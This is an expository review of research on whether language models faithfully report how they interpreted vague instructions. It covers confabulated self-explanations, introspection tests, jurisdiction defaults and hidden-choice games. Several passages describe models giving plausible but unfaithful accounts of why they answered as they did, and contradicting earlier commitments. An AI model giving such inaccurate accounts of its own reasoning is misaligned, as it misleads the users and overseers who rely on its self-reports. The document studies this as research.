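# Can language models faithfully report how they interpreted a vague instruction?

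## What it means to report a chosen reading, and how a model does it

A large language model is a program that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. People give these chatbots instructions that leave much unsaid, and the model has to fill in the gaps to answer. If asked afterwards how it interpreted the instruction, the model produces an explanation, usually a fluent one. Researchers disagree about how often such explanations match what really shaped the answer, and their methods for testing this draw heavily on older psychological research into how people explain their own behaviour.

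One short prompt will serve as the example throughout: "unemployment insurance and its coverage", typed into a chatbot with no country named. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, used it in an audit of whose rules chatbots apply. The five words leave open which country the user means and who is asking. They also leave open what "coverage" refers to, since the word could mean the workers a scheme protects or the money it pays them. Each of these is a choice point, something the instruction leaves open that the answer must settle. A reading is one way of settling them all, and the prompt allows at least these three:

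| Reading | Country | Audience | Meaning of "coverage" |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | United States | someone who has just lost a job | who qualifies, how much the states pay and for how long |
| Comparative | several, side by side | a student of social policy | which groups of workers each scheme includes |
| Generic | none | a curious general reader | what such insurance usually does, and on what conditions |

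A model can also ask which country the user means before choosing a reading. If it mostly gives the American answer when the instruction offers no guidance, the American reading is its default. Suppose it gives that answer here without mentioning the assumption. The user, who lives in Leipzig, then asks what it assumed and why, and the model's reply is its report.

### Where the report comes from

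A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every token in the conversation, each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, describes the central ones as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, this memory holds little more than the identity of the current token, and by the last it holds a prediction of the next. The model picks a token, appends it, and repeats the procedure. At some point the American answer became the likely one. This may have happened before the first word, or only after the model happened to write "your state" and the rest of the answer followed from that.

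The user's question is then added to the end of the conversation, and the model generates its report as new text, conditioned on everything above it. It has no log of the earlier decision to consult. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes the sceptical case on this basis, arguing that an explanation is an output like any other, produced by next-token prediction. Sarkar argues that a real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, parameters or activations behind the original answer, and that the model's explanation cannot reflect these if the model cannot access them while writing it. Sarkar proposes calling such explanations "exoplanations", because they stand outside the thing they explain. On this view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt does not help.

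The weak point in Sarkar's argument is the "if". In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a mechanism called attention lets the computation at a later token draw on activations computed at earlier ones. While it writes "I assumed the United States", the model can therefore draw on internal states that preceded the first American detail in the answer. This access is limited, because each layer can only use what lower layers computed at earlier tokens. Results from the last few layers before a word was chosen therefore reach hardly any of the layers producing the report. Ordinary training also does little to favour true explanations over merely plausible ones. Sarkar's impossibility claim therefore does not follow, but there is no guarantee that the model uses its access to earlier states when it writes the report.

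Some evidence suggests that a model can act on information it cannot yet state. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a model to choose products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters, each with hidden numerical weights on five attributes such as price or noise. Partway through training, its choices already followed the hidden weights well, with a correlation of 0.82. But when the researchers asked the model in a separate conversation to state the weights, its answers hardly matched the weights its choices implied (0.25). Later in the same training, which never included the reporting task, the match between stated and implied weights rose to 0.83, while the match between choices and hidden weights rose only to 0.92. The gap between acting on information and reporting it may well carry over to the Leipzig case, though the specific figures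 do not, because there the model can see its own answer and has not been trained on the assumption through repeated choices. *Verbalizable Representations* also presents evidence that Claude models can put a small set of internal representations into words but not the much larger volume of processing around them, and an assumption about a country could belong to either group.

### Accurate, faithful, privileged

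Suppose the model tells the user in Leipzig that it assumed the United States because "unemployment insurance" is the American term. The answer covers state agencies and federal law, so the report is accurate in the sense that it names the reading visible in the output. This accuracy doesn't depend on how the model arrived at the report.

A faithful report has to name what caused the output. Suppose a model answers a vague question about unemployment support with American rules and says it did so because the prompt used an American term. An experimenter can test this explanation with counterfactual edits, which change one feature of a prompt and run the model again. If replacing the term with "support for people out of work" still produces American rules, but translating the original prompt into Chinese produces China's, the evidence suggests that the model chose the American reading because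 the prompt was in English, and that the American term had little or no effect. The report is then accurate about the reading but unfaithful about its cause. It is also a confabulation, a plausible explanation produced without access to the real cause and without intent to deceive.

A report can be faithful without resting on privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside reader, whether a person or another model, lacks even with the same text and data. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of a hungry person, who feels the hunger while an onlooker has to infer it from rumbling noises and the time since lunch. An outside reader can see that an answer about state agencies is American, and one who knows that chatbots tend to follow the language of the prompt could also have named the right cause. Li (2024), in *Introspective Interpretability*,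 draws similar distinctions and tests for privileged access by checking whether a model explains itself better than a second model does, given equal resources for training and running and the same view of the first model's inputs and outputs.

Terminology varies in this literature. Atkinson and colleagues use "faithfulness" for what this report calls accuracy, and "grounding" for the requirement that a description arise from the process it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also uses "grounding", to mean that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. If a model says it is a transformer because its developers trained it to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded. Even a report that names the true cause of a behavior can be ungrounded. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits Morris and Plunkett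 with observing that a report may match the state it describes without depending on it. For example, training on American text might lead a model both to answer in the American way and to say that chatbots lean American, with no link between the two.

### How people explain their own choices

People do something similar. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked. In another study, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the rate of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide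 was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this position judge which causes would be plausible rather than consulting a memory of the process, so they are right whenever the real cause is plausible. Their paper describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this. Women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters had varied details such as her looks, her academic record and a spilled cup of coffee, and then said how each detail had affected their judgments of her. For judgments of her intelligence, their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, while guesses by observers who had seen only one-line descriptions of the details correlated 0.98. For how much they liked her, the readers' reports correlated −0.31 with the real effects, and the observers did no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct report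 is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people's reports to be wrong, and they conceded that some subjects may have denied an influence to avoid looking foolish. They also allowed that people might report accurately under better conditions. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticised their review of earlier research as selective and argued that their data could reflect what subjects thought the experimenters wanted. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) found that although the work was often cited, no empirical research programme had continued it. These limitations don't affect the criterion, which requires no assumptions about human psychology and applies to a language model unchanged.

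### Four routes to a correct report

When a model correctly reports the American reading, it may have reread its answer, drawn on general knowledge of what chatbots do, simulated answering again, or read an internal state left over from writing the answer. It may also have combined several of these methods in a single report.

The easiest method is rereading, since the answer is already in the conversation. As Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, one could give the whole conversation to a different model, which would continue as if it had written the answer itself. That second model would identify the American assumption just as correctly. It would have much less to go on if asked why the assumption was made, because the text contains little evidence of what led to the answer.

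Comșa and Shanahan nevertheless count some cases of a model rereading its own output as introspection. On their modest definition, a report qualifies if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. In their example, Google's Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from the sentence whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, was high or low. Temperature affects the sentence, and the sentence affects the judgment, so a correct judgment meets the definition. They reject another case, in which Gemini wrote a poem about elephants and said it had read the poem aloud several times while revising. That description most likely came from how human writers talk about their work.

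In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue that the definition is too loose. In their view, someone who wakes up, looks at a thermometer reading taken during sleep and concludes that they have a fever has not introspected. They require a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. When they tested four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high sampling temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. The models also judged their own temperature no better than other models did. The looser definition is enough if the user in Leipzig only wants to know which country the model assumed, because a model that rereads its answer and says "United States" has told them that. But meeting that definition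 gives the user no reason to prefer the model's explanation of why it assumed the United States to anyone else's.

A model can use general knowledge to explain why it chose a reading, as Nisbett and Wilson described people doing. A model trained on articles about chatbots may well have learned that they tend to assume American rules. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. When the models saw the exact test questions, their predictions correlated 0.24 with their behaviour; when they were asked the same question about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. The models were forecasting rates, not explaining a finished answer, so the results show that models could explain a reading this way, but not that they do. These explanations would fail for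 any model with unusual habits, such as one whose default reading is the comparative one.

Simulation is more specific to the model. The network that wrote the answer can process the prompt again and work out what it would say. In principle, it could do the same with the prompt in Chinese and discover that the language affects its answer. But a rerun may not repeat the original. A model that picks the American reading seven times in ten will tend to simulate an American answer, even when it actually wrote about Canada. Opinions differ on whether simulation counts as privileged access. An outside reader who has only the text cannot do it, but Li does not count it as privileged because a second model able to query the first could run the same simulations.

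The remaining possibility is that the model reads an internal state, which is what most people mean by introspection. Activations at the end of the prompt might encode "United States", and attention might carry that information forward into the report. A report made this way could reflect what happened on this occasion, including things the written answer doesn't reveal. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set a stricter standard. They note that all of a model's computations run over internal states, including those that label a film review as positive, which nobody calls introspection. For the strong notion, they require a second-order process, one that takes a representation of another of the system's computations as its input, and they argue that behaviour alone cannot establish it. Researchers can test a report about a reading without settling that dispute, by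 checking whether the report depends on the internal state.

One of the two basic tools researchers have for this is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. For example, they might record activations on many prompts, label each with the country the answer used, and train the classifier to predict the label. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. It may also reveal less about the model's internal states than it seems to. Singh and colleagues found that labels derived from a model's internal states could be predicted from the input alone about as accurately as the model itself predicted them.

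Steering changes a model's activations while it runs. For example, researchers might record activations on prompts about American benefits and on prompts about German ones, subtract one set from the other, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations to push it towards one country. The best-known use is concept injection, in which researchers add a concept this way and ask whether the model notices. If the injection also alters the answer, the model can detect the change by rereading the answer, so a test of the fourth route has to keep the wording of the answer fixed and change only the activations behind it.

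## Finding out which reading the answer used

To check a model's report of how it interpreted an instruction, we first need to know which reading the answer used. This must be judged from the answer alone, preferably by someone who hasn't seen the report, because people who know the explanation will tend to find it confirmed in the text. If an answer about unemployment insurance describes state agencies and federal law, a reader can tell within seconds that it assumed the United States. But many answers name no country or several, and few state their intended audience.

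### Choice points, values and coding rules

Researchers first need a list of the choice points and the values each one can take. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used language models to make such lists for 1,881 vague queries from chatbot benchmarks. A model wrote follow-up questions, such as how much biology the user knows, each with a set of possible answers. The researchers kept the questions that three different models all judged important, about nine per query. When people checked a sample, they judged roughly three quarters of the questions important and three quarters of the answer sets complete. So a short query can have more choice points than researchers will want to code, and an automatically written list will miss some of the values.

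Lists written by people have gaps too, because models sometimes choose readings that no person would think of. For example, someone who asks whether a thing was still the case in December, without naming a year, normally means last December. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, answered that Barack Obama was still president in December, that mammoths were still alive in December, and that the social status of Black people in Alabama in June was "Enslaved". It usually gave such answers a probability close to 100%. A coder choosing between last December and the one before could not classify these answers. One-word answers make this harder, since a "yes" about mammoths doesn't show whether the model meant one particular December or any December in history. When the Alabama question called for a full sentence, GPT-4.1 usually made clear that it was describing the distant past. Longer answers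 give coders more evidence, though asking for one may change the reading.

Each value then needs a written rule. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of how models handle information-seeking questions, includes a rule for spotting an American default. The coder first checks the query for signs of a country, such as "Medicare" or "NHS". If there are none, the coder flags answers that treat American regulators as the main authorities, present dollar amounts as universal norms, or cite American laws without noting that they are American. The coder does not flag an answer that prominently acknowledges its American scope. This exception makes sense for scoring bias, but anyone testing reports should drop it, because an answer that declares its American scope still uses the American reading. They should record the declaration separately, because a model that stated its assumption in the answer only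 has to repeat it in the report.

The list also needs a place for replies that ask for clarification instead of answering. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested models on factual questions with the thing each question was about removed. The models asked for clarification or refused on 33.7% of these prompts and answered the rest. A reply that only asks which country the user means doesn't choose a reading, so there is none for a later report to get right or wrong.

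### Sixty prompts without a country

The jurisdiction audit by Wang and Suresh applies this approach to a single choice, the country. They wrote 60 short noun phrases about public rules and services, including the one about unemployment insurance, and removed all country names, statutes, agencies and local terms. A bilingual researcher produced matching English and Mandarin Chinese versions. Seven models answered them: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B from American developers, and DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B from Chinese ones. Each model answered every phrase three times, first with no system prompt (instructions that a developer places ahead of the conversation), then with one asking for a helpful, direct and concise answer, and then with one demanding a single best answer. This produced 2,520 answers.

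One annotator, fluent in both languages, labelled all the answers by hand, seeing them in random order and without the models' names. Three of the six labels are for answers that rely on a single jurisdiction: the United States, China, or any other. "Multiple" covers answers that name at least two countries without treating one as primary, "Generic" covers general principles from which no country can be inferred, and "None" covers refusals and off-topic replies. For example, an answer that gives US federal tax brackets and mentions the IRS, the American tax agency, is labelled United States. If it also gives the Chinese brackets, it is labelled Multiple. An answer that includes only the general point that most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates is labelled Generic.

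A second coder relabelled 150 answers independently and agreed with the first on 125 of them, or 83.3%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected if both coders had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.78, which is good for this kind of work.

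Kappa fell to 0.72 when Wang and Suresh reduced the labels to two, a specific country or none. About half of all answers named a single country, so chance agreement on that question is around 50%, and a kappa of 0.72 implies that the coders agreed on about 86% of answers. About 21 of the 25 disagreements must therefore have been over whether an answer committed to a country, and the rest over which country it was. If a model reports "I assumed no particular country", scoring that report depends on the distinction coders find hardest, so even a model whose reports were always right would sometimes be marked wrong.

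Pooling the seven models gives these shares:

| System prompt | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
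| Single answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Single answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

Without a system prompt, the models answered English questions by comparing several countries about twice as often as they used American rules. They used Chinese rules for about half of the questions in Chinese, though the language itself may not have been the cause. Across all three system prompts, GPT-5.4 used American rules in 25% of its English answers and Gemini 3 Flash in 54%, so each model's default reading has to be established separately.

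Demanding a single answer raised the share of answers committed to one country from 37% to 76% for the American models, and from 44% to 72% for the Chinese ones. Nearly all of the increase came from English questions, where the pooled share rose from 28% to 91%. For Chinese questions it rose only from 52% to 57%, and more than two fifths of the answers remained generic. A general explanation also counts as a single answer. Wang and Suresh treat this condition as a test of what a model picks when it has to commit. It can't show what the same model assumed in an answer it gave freely, because a generic answer is still generic even if the model later gives an American one under pressure.

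The audit collected one answer for each combination of model, prompt, language and condition. That is enough to estimate shares across 60 topics, but not to establish a model's default for the unemployment insurance prompt. To establish that default, researchers have to run the same prompt many times. If a model uses the American reading 70% of the time, an estimate of that share from 30 answers will have a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

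*LUCid* (Okite, Misra and colleagues, 2026) found a similar default when testing whether models pick up facts about users from earlier conversations. When GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3.5-27B were given only the question, about 10% of their answers to location-dependent questions fitted the user's country, compared with nearly 100% when the prompt stated it. Most answers assumed the United States or another Western country. Including earlier conversations didn't always help. One user had talked about volunteering "here" while discussing the Dictionary of Canadian Biography, and then asked for the best law school in the country. GPT-5.4-mini was given that conversation but suggested Harvard, Yale and Stanford.

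### Who the answer was written for

Details such as the names of agencies show which country an answer assumes. Answers usually contain no such details about their assumed audience, so researchers have to infer it from the level and tone. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, a model first answers a query with no information about the user. An evaluator then rates that answer from 1 to 5 for each kind of user, such as those ranging from complete beginner to expert. The kind of user with the highest average rating across many queries is the best guess at the default audience.

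Malaviya and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the evaluator. GPT-4o's answers best suited people with a basic understanding of the topic, Western users, people on middle to high incomes, and young or middle-aged adults. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, as both models date from 2024. They were also uncertain at the time, because on the 25 queries per attribute that people rated as well, human and model ratings correlated at 0.65 for age group, 0.53 for cultural background and only 0.28 for income.

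*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to health and money questions that anyone might ask. OpenAI's o3 model rated how safe each answer was on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for detailed user profiles written by professionals. The answers scored about 5 without a profile, 5 to 6 for people in comfortable circumstances, and about 3 for highly vulnerable people, such as those with debts, chronic illness and little support. The paper concludes that an evaluator without context silently assumes an average user.

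The ratings don't establish that the models were writing for the comfortable user. Loose financial advice does more damage to someone in debt, so it would score lower for that person even if the model wasn't writing for any particular audience. The ratings of GPT-4o have the same problem, since a plain explanation may suit nearly everyone reasonably well.

*Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) uses a stricter rule, in which a judge must decide whether an answer better suits a child or an adult, based only on its style and the expertise it requires. The judge also sees example answers for each audience but must ignore any words and phrases they share with the answer being judged, since otherwise it might simply match vocabulary. This gives a clear label, but the judge cannot choose "neither", so even an answer written for no particular audience is labeled as suited to one or the other.

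### Writing the reading into the prompt

In a second test, researchers write each candidate reading into the prompt, run every version several times, and check which version's answers most resemble the original. For a prompt about unemployment insurance, one version would add "in the United States", another would ask for a comparison of several countries, and a third would ask for general principles only. If the original answer closely resembles the answers from the first version but not the others, it probably used the American reading.

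*Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) used this approach to infer which goal models default to when given none. GPT-4o's responses without a goal followed almost the same pattern as its responses when told to be informative, with a correlation of 0.99. For Llama-3.3-70B, the closest match was the instruction to be both informative and considerate, but the correlation was only 0.80.

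Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, turned a related idea into an algorithm called CircleClar. One of their examples is the question of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, which has different answers for the 1967 and 2016 films. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It asks the model several times to list all plausible answers and merges the lists.
2. For each answer, the model rewrites the question so that this answer would be the correct one, for example by adding "1967 animated film".
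3. The model answers the rewritten question several times.
4. CircleClar keeps the answer if it comes back more often than any other and at least as often as a set threshold.

Across three datasets and four models, CircleClar recovered the set of answers a model could give better than the alternatives in seven of twelve comparisons. The check in the last two steps removed many wrong candidates and few correct ones. However, CircleClar finds the readings a model can answer, not the one it used on a given occasion. It also can't find a reading that never came up in the first step, and the check won't catch a factual error that the model makes consistently.

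The comparison also fails when two readings lead to the same answer, which *Location Not Found* (Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues, 2026) calls a collision. If a model answers an Indonesian question about the legal drinking age with "21", it may have assumed the United States or Indonesia, because the age is the same in both. In another of the month questions, GPT-4.1 was asked who ruled Germany on 7 December and named Adolf Hitler, which fits every year from 1933 to 1944. A related question, whether the people ruling Germany on a given date were Nazis, was more informative. GPT-4.1 gave "yes" a probability of 100% for 7 December but only about 20% for 12 December. The attack on Pearl Harbor took place on 7 December 1941, so the model may well have been assuming 1941 for that date. Long answers collide less often, because two countries rarely share all the details of, for example, an unemployment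 scheme.

Even without collisions, the closest candidate may be the wrong one. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave a questionnaire on cultural values to JEV, a model that returns probabilities for fixed options and generates no text. JEV answered as various Saudi and American people, and also with no person described. In English, the answers with no person described were 61.5 points from the American ones and 111.0 from the Saudi ones. But the American and Saudi answers were only about 100 points apart, and nearly all of the 61.5 points lay in directions unrelated to the difference between them. So when no person was described, JEV was clearly not answering as the typical American it portrays when asked to.

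Repeating the original prompt guards against this mistake. A candidate should count as a match only if its answers are about as close to the original answers as the original answers are to each other. JEV gave almost identical answers every time, so random variation can't explain a gap of 61.5 points, and neither nationality would count as a match. A chatbot's answers vary more, which makes a poor match harder to rule out. Naming a country in the prompt can also make an answer longer or more detailed, so comparing the rules and institutions the answers describe is safer than comparing their wording.

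### Generic answers, mixed answers and biased coders

Generic answers are hard to label because an answer can describe a particular country without naming it. *WildSEEK* gives the example of "$250,000 insured" presented as if it applied everywhere. A coder who looks only for country names would call such an answer generic and mark the model's report "I assumed the United States" as wrong. Okite and colleagues also found that generic answers to location-dependent questions often remained centred on the West. Coders therefore need to check whether the amounts, deadlines and procedures in a seemingly general answer belong to a particular country.

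Other answers mix several readings. Mor-Lan and colleagues put 44 questions with no stated location, on topics such as laws and measurements, to 32 models in 12 languages. In the 11 languages other than English, half of the responses included the American answer, compared with the 26% expected if the models had favoured no country. Only 6.5% of responses replaced the local answer entirely with the American one, while 17.5% added it to a correct local answer, for instance by listing the American dialling code beside the Korean one for a question in Korean. A single label such as "I assumed the United States" would hide this difference and misdescribe an answer that lists three dialling codes. It is better to record every country that an answer covers and then mark the main one, if there is one.

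A report that names both a country and an audience may be right about one and wrong about the other, so it needs a separate label for each. For example, an answer might follow American rules but suit a student better than someone who has just lost a job. Wang and Suresh's labels cover only the country.

Finally, coders make default assumptions too. Someone who has always lived in the United States may label "contact your state office" as generic advice, while a reader in Leipzig might notice that it is American. Wang and Suresh avoided using language models as coders because these could bring in the same assumptions that the audit was meant to measure. Their human annotator could still see which language each answer was in, and may have expected Chinese answers to be about China. Translating all the answers into one language before labelling would reduce that risk.

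Automatic judges are much cheaper, and their labels often match people's. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with human labels on 92% of 80 judgments, and a second judge, GPT-5-mini, ranked models by American bias in almost the same order. For LUCid, a judge agreed with people on 100 answers with a kappa of 0.83, although that check covered every kind of user attribute, not just location. Two judges trained on similar text may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people from several countries. Where those people still disagree about an answer, it is fairest to exclude it from the score and report how many answers were excluded.

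## Checking whether the model settled on one reading

Labelling an answer as American shows which reading the text follows. When the model reports that it "chose" the American reading, it also implies that it made a choice at some point and that this choice led to the answer. For the prompt about unemployment insurance, there are three possibilities.

The model may have settled on a reading before writing, in which case its activations at the end of the prompt already represented the United States, and the answer depended on them. It may instead have settled while writing, opening with general sentences that suit any country and working out whose rules to use only when it reached a point that needed a country, such as how long payments last. Or it may have kept several readings open until the words it happened to sample were consistent with only one.

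This last possibility arises because a model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a random draw picks one. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, write the probability of the next word as an average over the possible grammatical analyses of the sentence so far. The same formula works for readings:

$$P(w \mid x) = \sum_r P(w \mid r, x)\,P(r \mid x),$$

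where $x$ is the text so far, $w$ the next word and $r$ a reading. Suppose the American reading has a weight of 0.7 and the comparative one 0.3, and that the phrase "your state" has a probability of 0.1 under the American reading and 0.001 under the comparative one. If the draw produces "your state", the weight of the American reading rises to 0.07/(0.07 + 0.0003), or 99.6%. The rest of the answer will almost certainly be American, because of a phrase that the model might easily not have written. The formula only describes behaviour, and the network need not contain anything that corresponds to these weights.

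### Running the prompt again

Repeating the prompt shows whether sampling decided the reading. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) point out in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the activations a model stores for a text depend only on that text and the model's fixed weights. Chance enters only when tokens are sampled. Suppose 30 runs give 21 American answers and nine comparative ones. Apart from tiny numerical differences, the model was in the same internal state before the first token of every run, so the difference in readings came from the sampled tokens rather than from that state.

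If all 30 answers are American, the prompt and the weights together probably determined the reading, though another reading that occurs up to about 10% of the time could have been missed. Reruns can't show whether the model settled on a reading before the first word or later, so answering that requires evidence from the activations.

Many current models also write hidden reasoning before they answer. A sentence in that reasoning, such as "the user is probably American", can settle how the model reads the instruction. The model samples this text too, so the reasoning may differ from run to run. Kocakir and Ugurdag note that many systems discard the reasoning after each turn, though newer Claude models keep it by default. If the reasoning is discarded, the model has to write its report without seeing the passage where it chose a reading.

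### Games with a secret

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, used the game of twenty questions to argue that a chatbot does not commit to a hidden choice. A person playing the game thinks of an object and sticks to it. They argued that the chatbot instead gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so many objects remain possible and each answer rules some out. If the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits, but regenerating that reply will sometimes produce a different object that fits equally well. This would not happen if it had picked one at the start. They added that having the chatbot record an object in a hidden monologue would easily solve the problem.

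They gave no figures for how often this happens, but later researchers have tested hidden choices in several ways. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10. They then asked, in separate conversations, whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, 200 times each. If a model has a number in mind and answers honestly, its ten rates of "yes" must add up to 1. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, so they almost always answered "no". One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which looks right, but its total was 2.18 when it had three numbers to choose from and 0.005 when it had 40. A model that tends to say "no" would get a low total even if it had picked a number, so a low total is not conclusive. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

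Contradictions can mislead in the same way. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other things by size, weight and so on. It contradicted itself in 173 of 200 games, and still did so in 145 of 200 when the researchers named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings. The lack of a secret therefore can't explain most of its failures.

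Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, had four open-weight models host the word game Hangman. After four turns, the researchers copied the conversation into separate branches. In one they asked for the secret word, and in each of the others they asked about one of five candidates that fitted the game so far. The models confirmed the word they had revealed in the first branch and rejected the other candidates in only 2–12% of games. This rose to 82–98% when the researchers preserved the models' private reasoning between turns, which gave the models somewhere to record their choice.

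In November 2026, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games in which ChatGPT Voice had to think of a five-digit number and score their guesses. It contradicted itself in all five. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685, but it then rejected that guess. They also simulated a host that never picks a number but always gives an answer that fits at least one number not yet ruled out. These games took 5.92 guesses on average, exactly as many as with a host that had fixed its number in advance. Similarly, an answer that follows American rules throughout is no evidence that the model chose them at the start, because it may have only stayed consistent with what it had already written.

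Baldelli and colleagues also prove that a model that sees only the public conversation cannot leave more than one secret possible and still answer as a fixed secret requires. Their proof assumes that the same conversation fits either of two secrets. It doesn't apply to a model that always picks "jazz" after the same opening, since that model can work out the same choice again at every turn. A strong default reading is similar, because the model arrives at it from the prompt each time and doesn't have to remember it.

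The games are more relevant to choices that never appear in the text. The first few sentences of an answer usually show which country the model assumed, but even the full answer may not show which audience it assumed. The model could then make up the report "I wrote this for a beginner" when asked, like the object it names at the end of twenty questions. To check, researchers can keep the answer fixed and regenerate the report several times. If half the reports name a beginner and half name a student, they aren't based on a settled choice, even if the model made one.

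### The same sequence in two conversations

Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity*, compared models' answers with explanations they gave separately. The OpenAI models they tested are now obsolete, but the design shows what such agreement can and can't establish. They used number sequences that more than one rule can continue, such as 7, 11, 15. The rule $4x + 3$, starting at $x = 1$, continues it with 19. Another rule multiplies $x$ by 3 and combines the result with 3 by "bitwise OR", which writes both numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever either has one. Starting at $x = 2$, this continues the sequence with 15:

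| $x$ | $3x$ | $3x$ in binary | Combined with 0011 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0110 | 0111 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 1001 | 1011 | 11 |
| 4 | 12 | 1100 | 1111 | 15 |
| 5 | 15 | 1111 | 1111 | 15 |

The researchers told the models which kinds of rule were possible and gave them worked examples. They asked for the next number in one conversation and the rule in another, and always took the model's most probable answer. A pair of answers counted as consistent if the rule produced the whole sequence, including the next number the model had given. The chance rate is how often each model's answers would have been consistent if it had picked at random among valid answers, given how often it got unambiguous sequences right.

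| Model | Consistent pairs | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 66.9% | 8.5% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 74.7% | 10.0% |
| gpt-4 | 82.2% | 15.2% |

Telling the models to choose at random when several rules fitted made little difference.

This consistency reflects a stable default rather than introspection. The same weights, given the same sequence, favoured the same rule both times. The model could not look back at its earlier choice, because the conversation about the rule contained neither the text nor the activations of the conversation about the next number. Similarly, a chatbot might use American rules in one chat and say in another that it would assume the user was in the United States. That statement would correctly predict the chatbot's behaviour, but it would not be evidence of how the chatbot arrived at the first answer.

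Bartsch and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether their own rules and numbers matched. The two older models said yes too often, and gpt-4 said yes too rarely. The researchers interpret these errors as a sign that the models have poor knowledge of their own consistency. But the question showed only a sequence and a rule and didn't say that the model had produced them, so a wrong answer may just reflect poor arithmetic.

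For text-davinci-003, the researchers could also see the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. Other correct continuations almost always ranked above every wrong one, but the paper's conclusion that models place significant weight on alternatives seems too strong. The median log probability was about −13.8 for correct alternatives and −20.7 for wrong answers. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual for OpenAI's interface, a typical alternative had a probability of about one in a million, and a typical wrong answer about one in a billion. The model evidently distinguished alternatives from errors, but random sampling would hardly ever have produced a typical alternative. When asked to list every valid answer, the models found at most 41% of the possible next numbers and 49% of the rules, so a model's own list of the readings it could have used may well be incomplete too.

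### Planning a rhyme

Research on rhyming couplets has looked for choices that models make before writing. The rhyme comes at the end of the second line, so researchers can check whether the model represents it before that line begins. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes two possible findings. The first is that a probe can decode the coming rhyme better from activations at the end of the first line than from those elsewhere. The second is that replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme makes the model switch to that rhyme, which would show that the model uses the information.

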